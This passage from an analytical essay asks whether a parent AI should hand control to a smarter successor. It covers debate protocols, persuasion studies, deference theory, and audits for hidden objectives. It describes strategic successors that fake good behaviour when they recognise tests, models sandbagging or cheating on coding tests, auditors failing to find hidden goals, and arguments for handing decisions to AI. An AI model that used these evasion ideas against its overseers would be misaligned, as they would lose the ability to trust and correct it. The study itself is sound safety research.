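For example, suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it is not prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but not which one. If he challenges a range that has no factor, Alice can defend her claim truthfully and win. If he challenges a range that has one, she divides it into ten smaller ranges and he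 has to guess again.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) says a better method should require little more effort from the honest debater than solving the problem would, and a fixed number of human judgements however long the problem is. For a contract, a person would read only a small, fixed number of sentences. The method avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that the judge could check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when a short version exists that another AI could follow.

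*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then has to choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she chose until they reach one the judge can check directly.

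Suppose Alice makes ten claims about ranges, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, his estimates will be off by about 0.01. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's errors, so she gains very little by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

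Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using only somewhat more computation than she does. This holds only if Alice makes a few claims at a time, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims can't change the conclusion much. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority changed. An argument that fails if any one of a thousand steps fails is much less stable, and could lose even if every step is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since their method can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. A parent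 using it would sometimes reject a good successor. They also had to correct their main theorem, because their earlier definition of stability made the proof fail.

### How well judges do in practice

The theorems assume a judge that makes no mistakes on the final step, or only mistakes that the mathematics allows for. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested real judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked them to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements in three short turns, and the judges chose again. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

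Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would have given 50%. When a single AI argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Weighted voting by groups of judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. They also report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions it hadn't covered, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

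The results for AI judges, which are more relevant to a parent AI, were mixed. When the judges were assigned no initial belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When copies of the same model discussed a case, a correct minority gave way more often than an incorrect one. A parent that consulted several copies of itself might therefore abandon the correct answer.

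In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a possible reason for mixed results like these. In their experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with a version that had no critic, debate improved the judge's performance in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

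In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to take its objections on trust. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a parent could test a critic on problems with known answers before relying on it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique might be enough. However, these problems all had answer keys, and the parent would have no answer key for its question about its successor's goals.

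### Claims about goals

Interactive proofs, like ordinary proofs, need a precisely stated claim. "My goals are yours" isn't precise unless somebody defines both sets of goals and what it means for them to match. If the parent had a formula for its own goals and the successor's exact program, it could ask for a proof that the program's average score by that formula, across every state of a simulated world, is above 90%. Calculating that average involves a very long sum, which interactive proofs can check. But the result would apply only to the simulation, and the parent would also need to know that the program it checked was the one it was about to put in charge.

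Debate doesn't need a formula for the parent's goals, because the parent judges the last step itself. Two debaters could help the parent decide whether it would approve of a particular plan. But the debate has to end with a claim the parent can check directly. It is hard to see how the question of whether a successor will still do what the parent wants in ten years could be broken down into such claims. Even a debater that knew the answer might have no evidence to show the parent.

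A successor whose goals differ from its parent's can also pass these tests by answering honestly. It has no reason to lie about a sum if it will probably be caught, and telling the truth about the sum doesn't hinder its goals. A pass therefore gives the parent good reason to believe the claim, but it doesn't change the probability that the successor shares the parent's goals.

These methods may be more useful to a parent that decides to stay, because it can use the smarter system as an adviser and check the advice without having to trust the system's goals. Better ways of questioning a successor make staying more valuable, so they can be a reason not to hand over.

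### Persuasion

A parent that talks to its successor and decides whether it is convinced has no guaranteed limit on its chance of accepting a false claim. Suppose it thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true. If the claim is about a sum and passes one run of the sum-check protocol, which has at most a 2% chance of accepting a false claim, the probability rises to about 93%. But if the successor would convince the parent 90% of the time whether or not the claim was true, the probability stays at 20% even after the parent is convinced.

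In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive current AIs and humans are in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The elite debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AIs shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI raised donations by about 21p, and talking to a professional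 fundraiser raised them by about 7p.

The AIs' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

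A parent should therefore not treat its change of mind as good evidence that the successor is right, especially after a long and fluent argument. But the experiment used conversations between AIs and people, mostly about political opinions, and the people had no particular reason to check what they heard. An AI parent might be harder to persuade, or it might have weaknesses that people don't. It could also look up facts, take as long as it liked, and reject any claim it couldn't verify. The experiment doesn't show that AIs persuade people only of false things, since a strong case for a true claim can also contain many facts.

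When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would do little to help a parent that had already handed over to its successor, but it suggests precautions. The parent could limit the successor to short messages, wait before deciding, and show the argument to a copy of itself that hadn't taken part in the conversation. If the copy had the same weaknesses, though, the same argument might persuade it too.

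## When greater intelligence is enough for a good outcome

A parent AI that has tested and questioned its successor may be sure that the successor is the better mind. Philosophers who study deference, which means letting another agent's judgment settle a belief or a choice, have worked out when it follows that the successor will also make better choices and that the parent should hand over. Their result assumes that both agents want the same things. A parent that wants to rely on intelligence alone therefore needs some other assumption about what is good.

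### Trusting an expert's decisions

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that a person defers to an expert if, for any decision, they would rather use the expert's probabilities than their own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney.

Adopting whatever opinions the expert turns out to have doesn't work if the expert is "modest", meaning unsure that its own opinions are the expert ones. A person who learns what the expert thinks then knows something the expert is unsure of, so their opinions can't be identical. A popular alternative is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert, but this rule permits deference to an expert that is always wrong. In one example with two possible states of the world, the expert always gives the wrong one a probability of 80%, so anyone who let it bet for them would always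 lose.

Dorst and colleagues build on a condition called Trust. In its simple form, if you learn that the expert's probability for a claim is at least t, yours should be at least t too. For example, if you learn that a forecaster thinks rain is at least 70% likely, you should think so too. The full version applies the same rule to probabilities given that some other claim is true. But you can satisfy even the full version and still expect to lose by letting the expert decide. They describe a bet that wins 29 in one state, loses 3 in a second and loses 13 in a third. In every state, the expert expects a gain and takes the bet, but a person who satisfies Trust can still expect to lose 0.26 on it.

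They therefore extend the condition from claims to quantities, such as amounts of rain or money. Total Trust requires that, for every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the person's own estimate. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person satisfies Total Trust exactly when they expect the expert's choice to be at least as good as their own in every possible decision.

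In this theorem, the expert picks the option with the highest expected utility, using its own probabilities but the utility function of the person who defers. A parent can totally trust its successor's beliefs and still have no reason to hand over, because the successor may use those beliefs to pursue different goals.

Suppose two states are equally likely, and a bet pays 10 if it matches the actual state and 0 if it doesn't. Alone, the parent can only guess, so its expected payoff is 5. The successor knows the state. If it shares the parent's goals, it will bet correctly and the parent will get 10. If its goals are opposed to the parent's, it will bet incorrectly and the parent will get 0. If p is the probability that it shares the parent's goals, the parent's expected payoff from deferring to it is 10p, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.5.

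Making the successor more or less intelligent doesn't change this threshold. If the successor identifies the state correctly with probability a, deferring is worth

10[pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)] = 5 + 5(2a − 1)(2p − 1).

If the successor does better than chance, deferring to it is worth more than 5 only when p is above 0.5. With p = 0.3, deferring is worth 3.8 if the successor is right 80% of the time and only 3 if it is always right, so the parent loses more by deferring to the smarter successor.

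Even if the parent asked the successor for the state and placed the bet itself, a successor with opposed goals would name the wrong state. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about what an expert believes, not what it says. Exactly opposed goals are probably rare. A successor with no interest in the bet might choose at random, which is no worse than the parent's guess, or it might spend the parent's money on something else.

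### Wanting what a wiser mind would choose

A parent AI might aim to do whatever a wiser mind would choose, rather than pursue a fixed list of things it wants. It would then seem to have a good reason to defer to a wiser mind. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses goals of this kind for AIs that people build. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* defines the approach as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

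Bostrom considers two versions. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI does what people would have wished if they had developed further under favourable conditions. Under moral rightness, it uses its superior abilities to work out what is morally right, and does that. Bostrom also proposed a principle of epistemic deference. In the EA Forum's summary, people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs.

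A parent AI that hands down a fixed goal also hands down any mistake in it. If the goal is instead indirect, such as doing what the parent would want if it understood more, a smarter successor can find and correct the mistake.

This plan runs into a problem with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A successor could know exactly what the parent would want after reflection and still care only about calculating pi. Epistemic deference would justify adopting the successor's beliefs, but not letting it act. A commenter in *superintelligence 14 motivation selection methods*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes indirect normativity as motivating an AI to work out people's goals and then satisfy them, but this still requires somebody to give the AI that motive.

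An indirect goal may be easier to pass on than a long list of values, since the parent AI has to establish only one motive and can leave the details to the successor. This could make alignment easier, but the parent still has to check what the successor wants.

A test of intelligence would be enough in one case, where the parent AI's final goal is for the most intelligent mind available to get whatever it wants. Every smarter successor would serve this goal. But the parent would then have to approve of a successor that used up the whole world to calculate pi. Most people who want to follow a wiser mind mean one with good judgment about what to pursue, and the parent would need to test for that separately.

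A parent that stays in charge can also learn from a smarter mind without deferring to it completely. In *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, Tsai and Ku (2024) propose this approach for people and call it "epistemic heed". People would use their own reason as much as possible while taking account of a superintelligence's output whenever they can.

### Whether intelligent minds become moral

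Intelligence would also be enough if moral truths exist, every sufficiently intelligent mind discovers and follows them, and the parent wants what is moral. Dung examines two arguments for this kind of convergence in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

The first argument is that moral reasoning is part of reasoning. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well, and should see that it is not worth devoting everything to making paperclips. Peter Railton suggests, based partly on research on cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that minds learn to respond to evidence and to moral considerations together, so removing one ability might damage the other. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century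 supported Nazi Germany.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers and have no interest in doing what they recommend. It could also reconsider its goals without having a motive to change them, because an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, would usually end up with fewer paperclips if it gave up that goal.

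People sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral reasoning as stepping back from one's motivations and choosing whether to act on them. If every intelligent mind did this, no intelligent mind would have fixed goals. Dung answers that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. He adds that training may set an AI's final goals independently of its reasoning, even if human goals work differently.

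The second argument, from Olle Häggström, combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Philosophers call the third claim moral internalism. Together, the three claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

Many specialists accept at least one of these claims. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey about 65% of philosophers who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks people who believe in moral truths are less likely to be internalists. Many internalists hold a weaker version, in which moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational,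 or provide motivation that other desires can override.

Even the strongest version of internalism doesn't give the parent what it needs. Consider a professor of ethics who always knows the right answer and feels no desire to act on it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor's statements are not sincere moral judgments. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't really made a moral judgment. The parent can test whether its successor gives the right answers in ethics, but to tell whether the successor sincerely makes moral judgments, it would have to find out what motivates the successor, which it hoped to avoid.

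In a passage that *the domain of orthogonality* quotes, Bostrom argues that an agent might be flawless at choosing means to its ends without fully understanding the moral facts. This could be true even if anyone who did fully understand them would act on them.

Dung also argues, more practically, that developers can use reinforcement learning to train AIs to be excellent at maximising almost any reward. Some game-playing AIs have learned to move in circles forever because it earns points. This evidence is limited because the reward may not determine what a trained AI wants, as Salib's metal-bending example showed. Dung also leaves open whether training on any reward could produce an AI that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some goals allow an AI to learn such abilities, intelligence would be evidence about goals after all.

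The most promising reply to the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence may correlate with good goals in the minds that training produces. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist, but training might still produce some goals far more often than others. Suppose 20% of a parent AI's candidate successors have good goals, and 80% of those and 40% of the others pass an intelligence test. A candidate that passes has a one-in-three chance of having good goals. The parent would need evidence that such a correlation exists in the kinds of minds it can build, and well-educated humans are a poor sample of those minds.

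If every sufficiently intelligent mind became moral, an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could not pass that goal on to a successor that intelligent. People might welcome this, but the AI would have a reason not to build the successor.

### Successors that are valuable in themselves

Some people think a successor could be good even if it shared neither its maker's goals nor humanity's. Daniel Faggella, who hosts an interview series called The Trajectory, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor". Samuel describes this in *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it. On Nonzero (2026), Faggella and the journalist Robert Wright discuss two traits of a worthy successor and several kinds of succession to avoid, so even Faggella doesn't think that every smarter AI would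 be a good successor.

His guests set different conditions. For the astronomer Martin Rees, the condition is consciousness, according to the title of his episode of The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Another episode presents Carlsmith's view that the successor should be a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

If the parent values a flourishing successor for its own sake, the replacement threshold can disappear. Suppose staying is worth 10, a successor that shares the parent's other goals is worth 100, and one that doesn't is still worth 50 because its life is good. Either successor is better than staying, so the parent should hand over however unlikely the successor is to share its other goals. But the value of 50 depends on the successor flourishing, and a smart AI might have no experiences at all.

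How much a test of intelligence could show depends on what makes a mind matter. *Superhuman Moral Standing*, by Schwitzgebel, considers several theories:

- If pleasure and pain matter, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a human might count for more. A test of intelligence doesn't measure happiness.
- If rational capacities matter, a mind with vastly superior ones might have superhuman moral standing, although Kant, who based moral standing on reason, did not think it came in degrees like this. Here a test of intelligence would be directly relevant.
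- If what matters is a capacity to flourish in activities such as close friendship, the parent would have to find out whether its successor can take part in them.

Paul Christiano's *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018) distinguishes an AI whose wellbeing matters from an AI whose goals it would be good to fulfil. A successor could be capable of great suffering, and so deserve protection, but still want to make everyone else suffer. Proof that a successor matters morally would give the parent a reason to treat it well, but not necessarily to put it in charge.

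Defenders of worthy successors can reply that goals this bad are unlikely, or that the successor's own happiness could outweigh the harm it does. The parent would need evidence for the first claim. The second depends on how much happiness there is and whether one being's happiness can make up for another's suffering.

### The case for handing off to reflective AI

The most detailed recent argument for handing over to wiser minds is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Matthew Adelstein, then a visiting scholar there, wrote it under the pseudonym Bentham's Bulldog. He argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. His argument concerns humans and AI, but it applies equally to a parent AI that doubts its own values.

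He thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, much better at reasoning, and fast enough to deal with a rapidly changing world. He wants them to be reflective, meaning they change their values in response to good moral arguments. He argues that every past society made serious moral errors, so it would be suspicious if the present one hadn't. An AI that preserved current values would preserve current errors too.

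He compares three kinds of future. In the best, the right values guide everything. In the second, AI follows a compromise between reasonable moral views. In the third, which he expects if people stay in charge, no particular set of values guides what happens. He guesses that the second is worth less than a tenth of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the second. If so, keeping people in charge is worth less than 1 on a scale where the best future is worth 100.

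On these estimates, the replacement threshold is 0.01 if a successor with bad goals would be worthless, but 0.505 if it would create suffering as bad as the best future is good. The estimates make a handover attractive but don't justify a careless one. They also leave out the option of waiting, which would make staying worth much more than 1.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose handing over to an AI just because it is smart. Before most decisions pass to AI, he wants evidence of six things:

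- The AIs are aligned. They have no hidden plans, as shown by good behaviour when they had important chances to misbehave, or by advances in interpretability.
- They are good at philosophy and willing to change their minds.
- They don't want to lock in their present values.
- Their preferences are coherent and stable unless they have good reasons to change them.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they will make.
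- They have done well with less important decisions, such as running a company.

He says nobody should hand over to a smarter successor until they are sure they have solved alignment, unless the alternative is worse. He expects people to be able to verify this fairly soon after advanced AI arrives, and says that in 500 years they will either know or be dead. He may be right, but a parent AI would have to know that it had solved alignment before it handed over.

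One of his analogies also depends on alignment. He compares human control over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The beginner should defer to Carlsen because both want to win. If Carlsen had secretly bet on the opponent, his skill would be a reason for the beginner to keep the veto.

Another objection is that people may not care about moral truths that conflict with their values. An environmentalist might want to protect forests even if philosophy showed that something else mattered more. Bentham's Bulldog compares the environmentalist to someone about to drink poison unknowingly, who has a reason to stop because they would want to if they knew more. The analogy is imperfect because learning about the poison changes what the person does to stay alive, whereas moral reflection might change what they want. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which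 humans control the solar system and reflective AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe.

A reader on Forethought's site asked why an AI aligned to human values would endorse a different morality, and whether it would become misaligned if it did. The answer depends on whether people want the AI to follow their present values or the values they would accept after reflection. If they want the latter, a change in the AI's values could be what they asked for, but they would need a way to tell it from a malfunction.

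*Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman for judging an AI's moral reasoning. Developers would train several superintelligences with different ways of forming beliefs and see which did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields like mathematics and forecasting. They would then trust the winner's answers to moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

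This is the closest anyone comes to using a test of intelligence as a test of moral judgment, but Bentham's Bulldog admits it might fail. Methods that work in science might not work in ethics, where the answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. A strategic successor could also answer every checkable question honestly and lie only about the moral ones.

### Choices the parent can't understand

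In the cases so far, the parent could say what it wants. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers minds so far apart that the weaker one lacks the concepts to do so. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans to do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts. He then asks whether the ants would be satisfied, assuming the humans really do follow their instructions.

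In the first of seven imagined memoirs, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, but never study disease. When ants start dying in large numbers, nobody knows what to do. In the second, humans can act freely and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the colonies. Ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so they might see only that humans keep defending them.

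Other memoirs describe safer arrangements. In the first, humans can only give the ants information, and they can't explain infectious disease to them. In the second, humans can take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop a drug to kill the fungus. In both cases the fungus spreads and many ants die. In the third, humans can do anything except change the ants' way of life. They spread across the galaxy to protect anthills on Earth, and the ants never get to live anywhere else.

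In the last memoir, humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. A council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is always a fact about what ants would want in such cases, because they would have to be very different creatures to understand the choice. If the council simply decided to maximise the ants' pleasure, it would be acting mostly on its own view of what is good for them.

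Missing preferences are a problem for the deference theorem as well as for indirect goals, because the theorem requires a utility for every option in every state. An ant, for example, has no preference about travelling near the speed of light, so even a perfectly obedient human couldn't make that choice from the ant's goals alone and would have to add some values of their own.

A parent AI and its successor may be much closer to each other than people are to a superintelligence. Conitzer considers whether people, with enough effort and help, could understand whatever a superintelligence understands, but he sees no good reason to be confident that they could. He also thinks that an AI able to build a superintelligence would probably know about as little as people do about how things look to one.

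Conitzer suggests that people might be more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence if there are moral truths, since it would be more likely than humans to find them. It would still need to be inclined to do what is right, either naturally or because of its training. People would also have to accept the result. He asks whether they would be willing to let humanity gradually go extinct and to fill the universe with a society of lizards, if that turned out to be right.

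### What a test of intelligence can replace

What the parent has to test therefore depends on what it thinks is good:

| What the parent counts as good | Is a test of intelligence enough? | What else it must test |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the most intelligent mind wants | Yes | Nothing |
| The existence of a more rational mind, whatever it does | Yes | Nothing |
| What is morally right, if all sufficiently intelligent minds find and follow it | Yes, if the test shows that the successor is intelligent enough | Nothing |
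| What is morally right, if intelligent minds find it but may not follow it | No | Whether the successor wants to do what is right |
| What the parent would want after reflection | No | Whether the successor wants to find this out and act on it |
| A flourishing successor | No | Whether it has a good life and how it treats others |
| The parent's present goals | No | Whether the successor shares them |

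The first two views are simple, but few people would accept them after considering what the successor might do. The third is more attractive but depends on a disputed claim about all sufficiently intelligent minds.

A parent can rely on that claim without being certain of it. Suppose the parent wants what is morally right and gives a 30% chance to the view that all sufficiently intelligent minds follow morality. The parent thinks only 5% of smart successors would do so if that view is false. The chance that a smart successor has good goals is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.34. That is above the threshold of 0.10 from the earlier example, in which a bad successor is worthless. If a bad successor would do serious harm, the threshold is 0.55, so the parent also needs evidence about the successor's character.

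## What behaviour and internals reveal about the successor's goals

A parent AI can look for evidence of its successor's goals by interacting with the successor and observing its answers and actions, or by inspecting its code, weights, training data, or internal activity while it works. Interaction is possible whatever the successor's design, but good behaviour is weak evidence if the successor has a reason to fake it.

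### What a run of passed tests proves

Suppose the parent gives its successor a series of tests, each with an opportunity to do something the parent would reject. Before testing, the parent thinks there is an 80% chance that the successor shares its goals, a 10% chance that it has other goals and acts on them openly, and a 10% chance that it is a strategic successor, which has other goals but hides them.

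A successor that shares the parent's goals passes each test with probability 0.99, because it occasionally makes a mistake. An openly different one passes with probability 0.7. A strategic successor knows what the parent wants to see, so it also passes with probability 0.99. If the results of the tests are independent for each kind of successor, Bayes' rule gives the probability of shared goals after n passes:

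P(shared goals) = (0.8 × 0.99^n) / (0.8 × 0.99^n + 0.1 × 0.7^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n).

| Tests passed | Shares the parent's goals | Openly different | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.824 | 0.073 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.872 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.886 | 0.003 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 0.889 | 0.0001 | 0.111 |

After 20 passes, the chance that the successor is openly different is only about one in 9,000. But the chance that it is strategic has risen slightly, and the probability of shared goals has almost stopped rising. More tests of the same kind cannot raise that probability above 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89, because 0.7^n approaches zero as n grows and the two 0.99^n terms cancel.

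Whether 0.89 is enough depends on the replacement threshold. In the earlier example, a bad successor is worth −100 and the threshold is 0.55, so the parent would have replaced itself without any tests. If a bad successor is worth −1,000, the threshold rises to about 0.92, and no number of these tests would be enough. The tests change the decision only if the threshold is between 0.80 and 0.89.

The limit also depends on the parent's initial estimate. If the parent had considered strategic successors as likely as good ones, the probability of shared goals could never have risen above one half.

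### Evidence that a strategic successor can't easily fake

The tests stop helping because good and strategic successors pass them equally often. To learn more, the parent needs evidence that one kind of successor is more likely to produce than the other. It could get this from situations the successor doesn't recognise as tests, choices where acting like a good successor would set back a strategic successor's goals, or inspection of the successor's internals.

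*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research reporting that current models sometimes recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. A successor that recognised most tests could still reveal its goals in the rest. Suppose a strategic successor recognises nine tests in ten and passes those at the good successor's rate of 0.99, but passes only half of the tests it mistakes for real situations. Its overall pass rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941, slightly below the good successor's. After 20 passes, the probability of shared goals is about 0.96, which is above even the threshold of 0.92.

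The parent may not know how many tests the successor recognised. A patient successor could also pass every test without recognising any, by treating every situation as a possible test until the handover was complete.

Tests that require the successor to give up something it wants have a similar weakness. Suppose a strategic successor could gain 5 units of what it wants by betraying the parent now, but expects a handover to bring it 1,000. If betrayal would end its chances of a handover, it should behave well as long as doing so gives it more than a 0.5% chance of one, even if it is certain that the opportunity to betray is real. To tempt it, the parent would have to offer something nearly as valuable as the handover, and could then lose nearly as much from the test as from a bad handover.

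A successor can be inspected even if it is unwilling to reveal its goals. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if a model can recognise tests, an absence of observed failures is no longer strong evidence that the model is safe. The paper recommends examining the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers can test inspection by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking people who don't know the objective to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. All three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. A fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

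This suggests that inspection helps, but the one unsuccessful team might just have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison also doesn't show which mattered more. A parent that built its successor would usually have both, unless the successor or another AI had produced the training data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

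An investigator that could only chat with the models succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used another AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the model sometimes revealed what it had learned to hide in conversation. Tools for examining or altering the model's internal activity did worse than that tool, and some did worse than chat alone.

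These results seem to conflict with those of Marks and colleagues, but the investigator did not have the models' training data. It also made poor use of some of the evidence it had. One model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. An inspection tool revealed internal features related to the format of programming tests, but the investigator asked the model generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Inspection helped a lot with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation. Chat alone revealed the scepticism in 1 run out of 16, while one inspection tool raised the figure to 8 and another to 14.

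How the models acquired their behaviour also made a large difference to how hard they were to audit. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were fairly easy. The hardest had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be easier to audit than ones whose unwanted behaviour develops less directly.

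An AI auditing its successor would also need to know how often the audit wrongly flags an aligned model as misaligned. AuditBench can't measure this rate, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour to find. But it found that one tool meant to make models more honest often led them to claim misalignment they didn't have, which is a reason to expect false alarms.

Suppose an audit wrongly accuses 5% of good successors. After 20 passed tests, the odds that the successor is good rather than strategic are 8 to 1. If the audit would catch 58% of strategic successors but finds nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.95/0.42, giving about 18 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. If it would catch only 22.2%, the probability rises to 0.91, below the 0.92 threshold. These figures are only illustrations, because a habit of flattery is not the same as a long-term plan to deceive.

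Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors in one experiment could not, through interaction alone, identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that the experiment had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often its methods would succeed. It also found that methods can look better once people know which models are sandbagging.

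Auditing a model through conversation works best when the model reveals the problem itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. Some models mentioned their bias in their written reasoning far more often than others, and how often they did so correlated at 0.79 with the success of audits that did not inspect the models' internals. A strategic successor would try not to mention its goals at all, so success with models that mention their biases may be weak evidence of how well the parent would do.

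### What shared starting weights can pass on

The parent might have better evidence about a successor that shares its architecture, or computational design. Two AIs with the same architecture can still begin training with different random weights, the values of their parameters. If the parent makes the successor by modifying a copy of itself, the two share both their architecture and their starting weights.

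In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that models with a common starting point can pass on traits through apparently unrelated data. They called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" copy of the original model on those numbers. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that the student named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The method can also pass on violent tendencies, even when the training data contains no references to violence.

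Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its answer to a number question is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. If training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, the teacher's answer to the number question also changes from 0 to 1.

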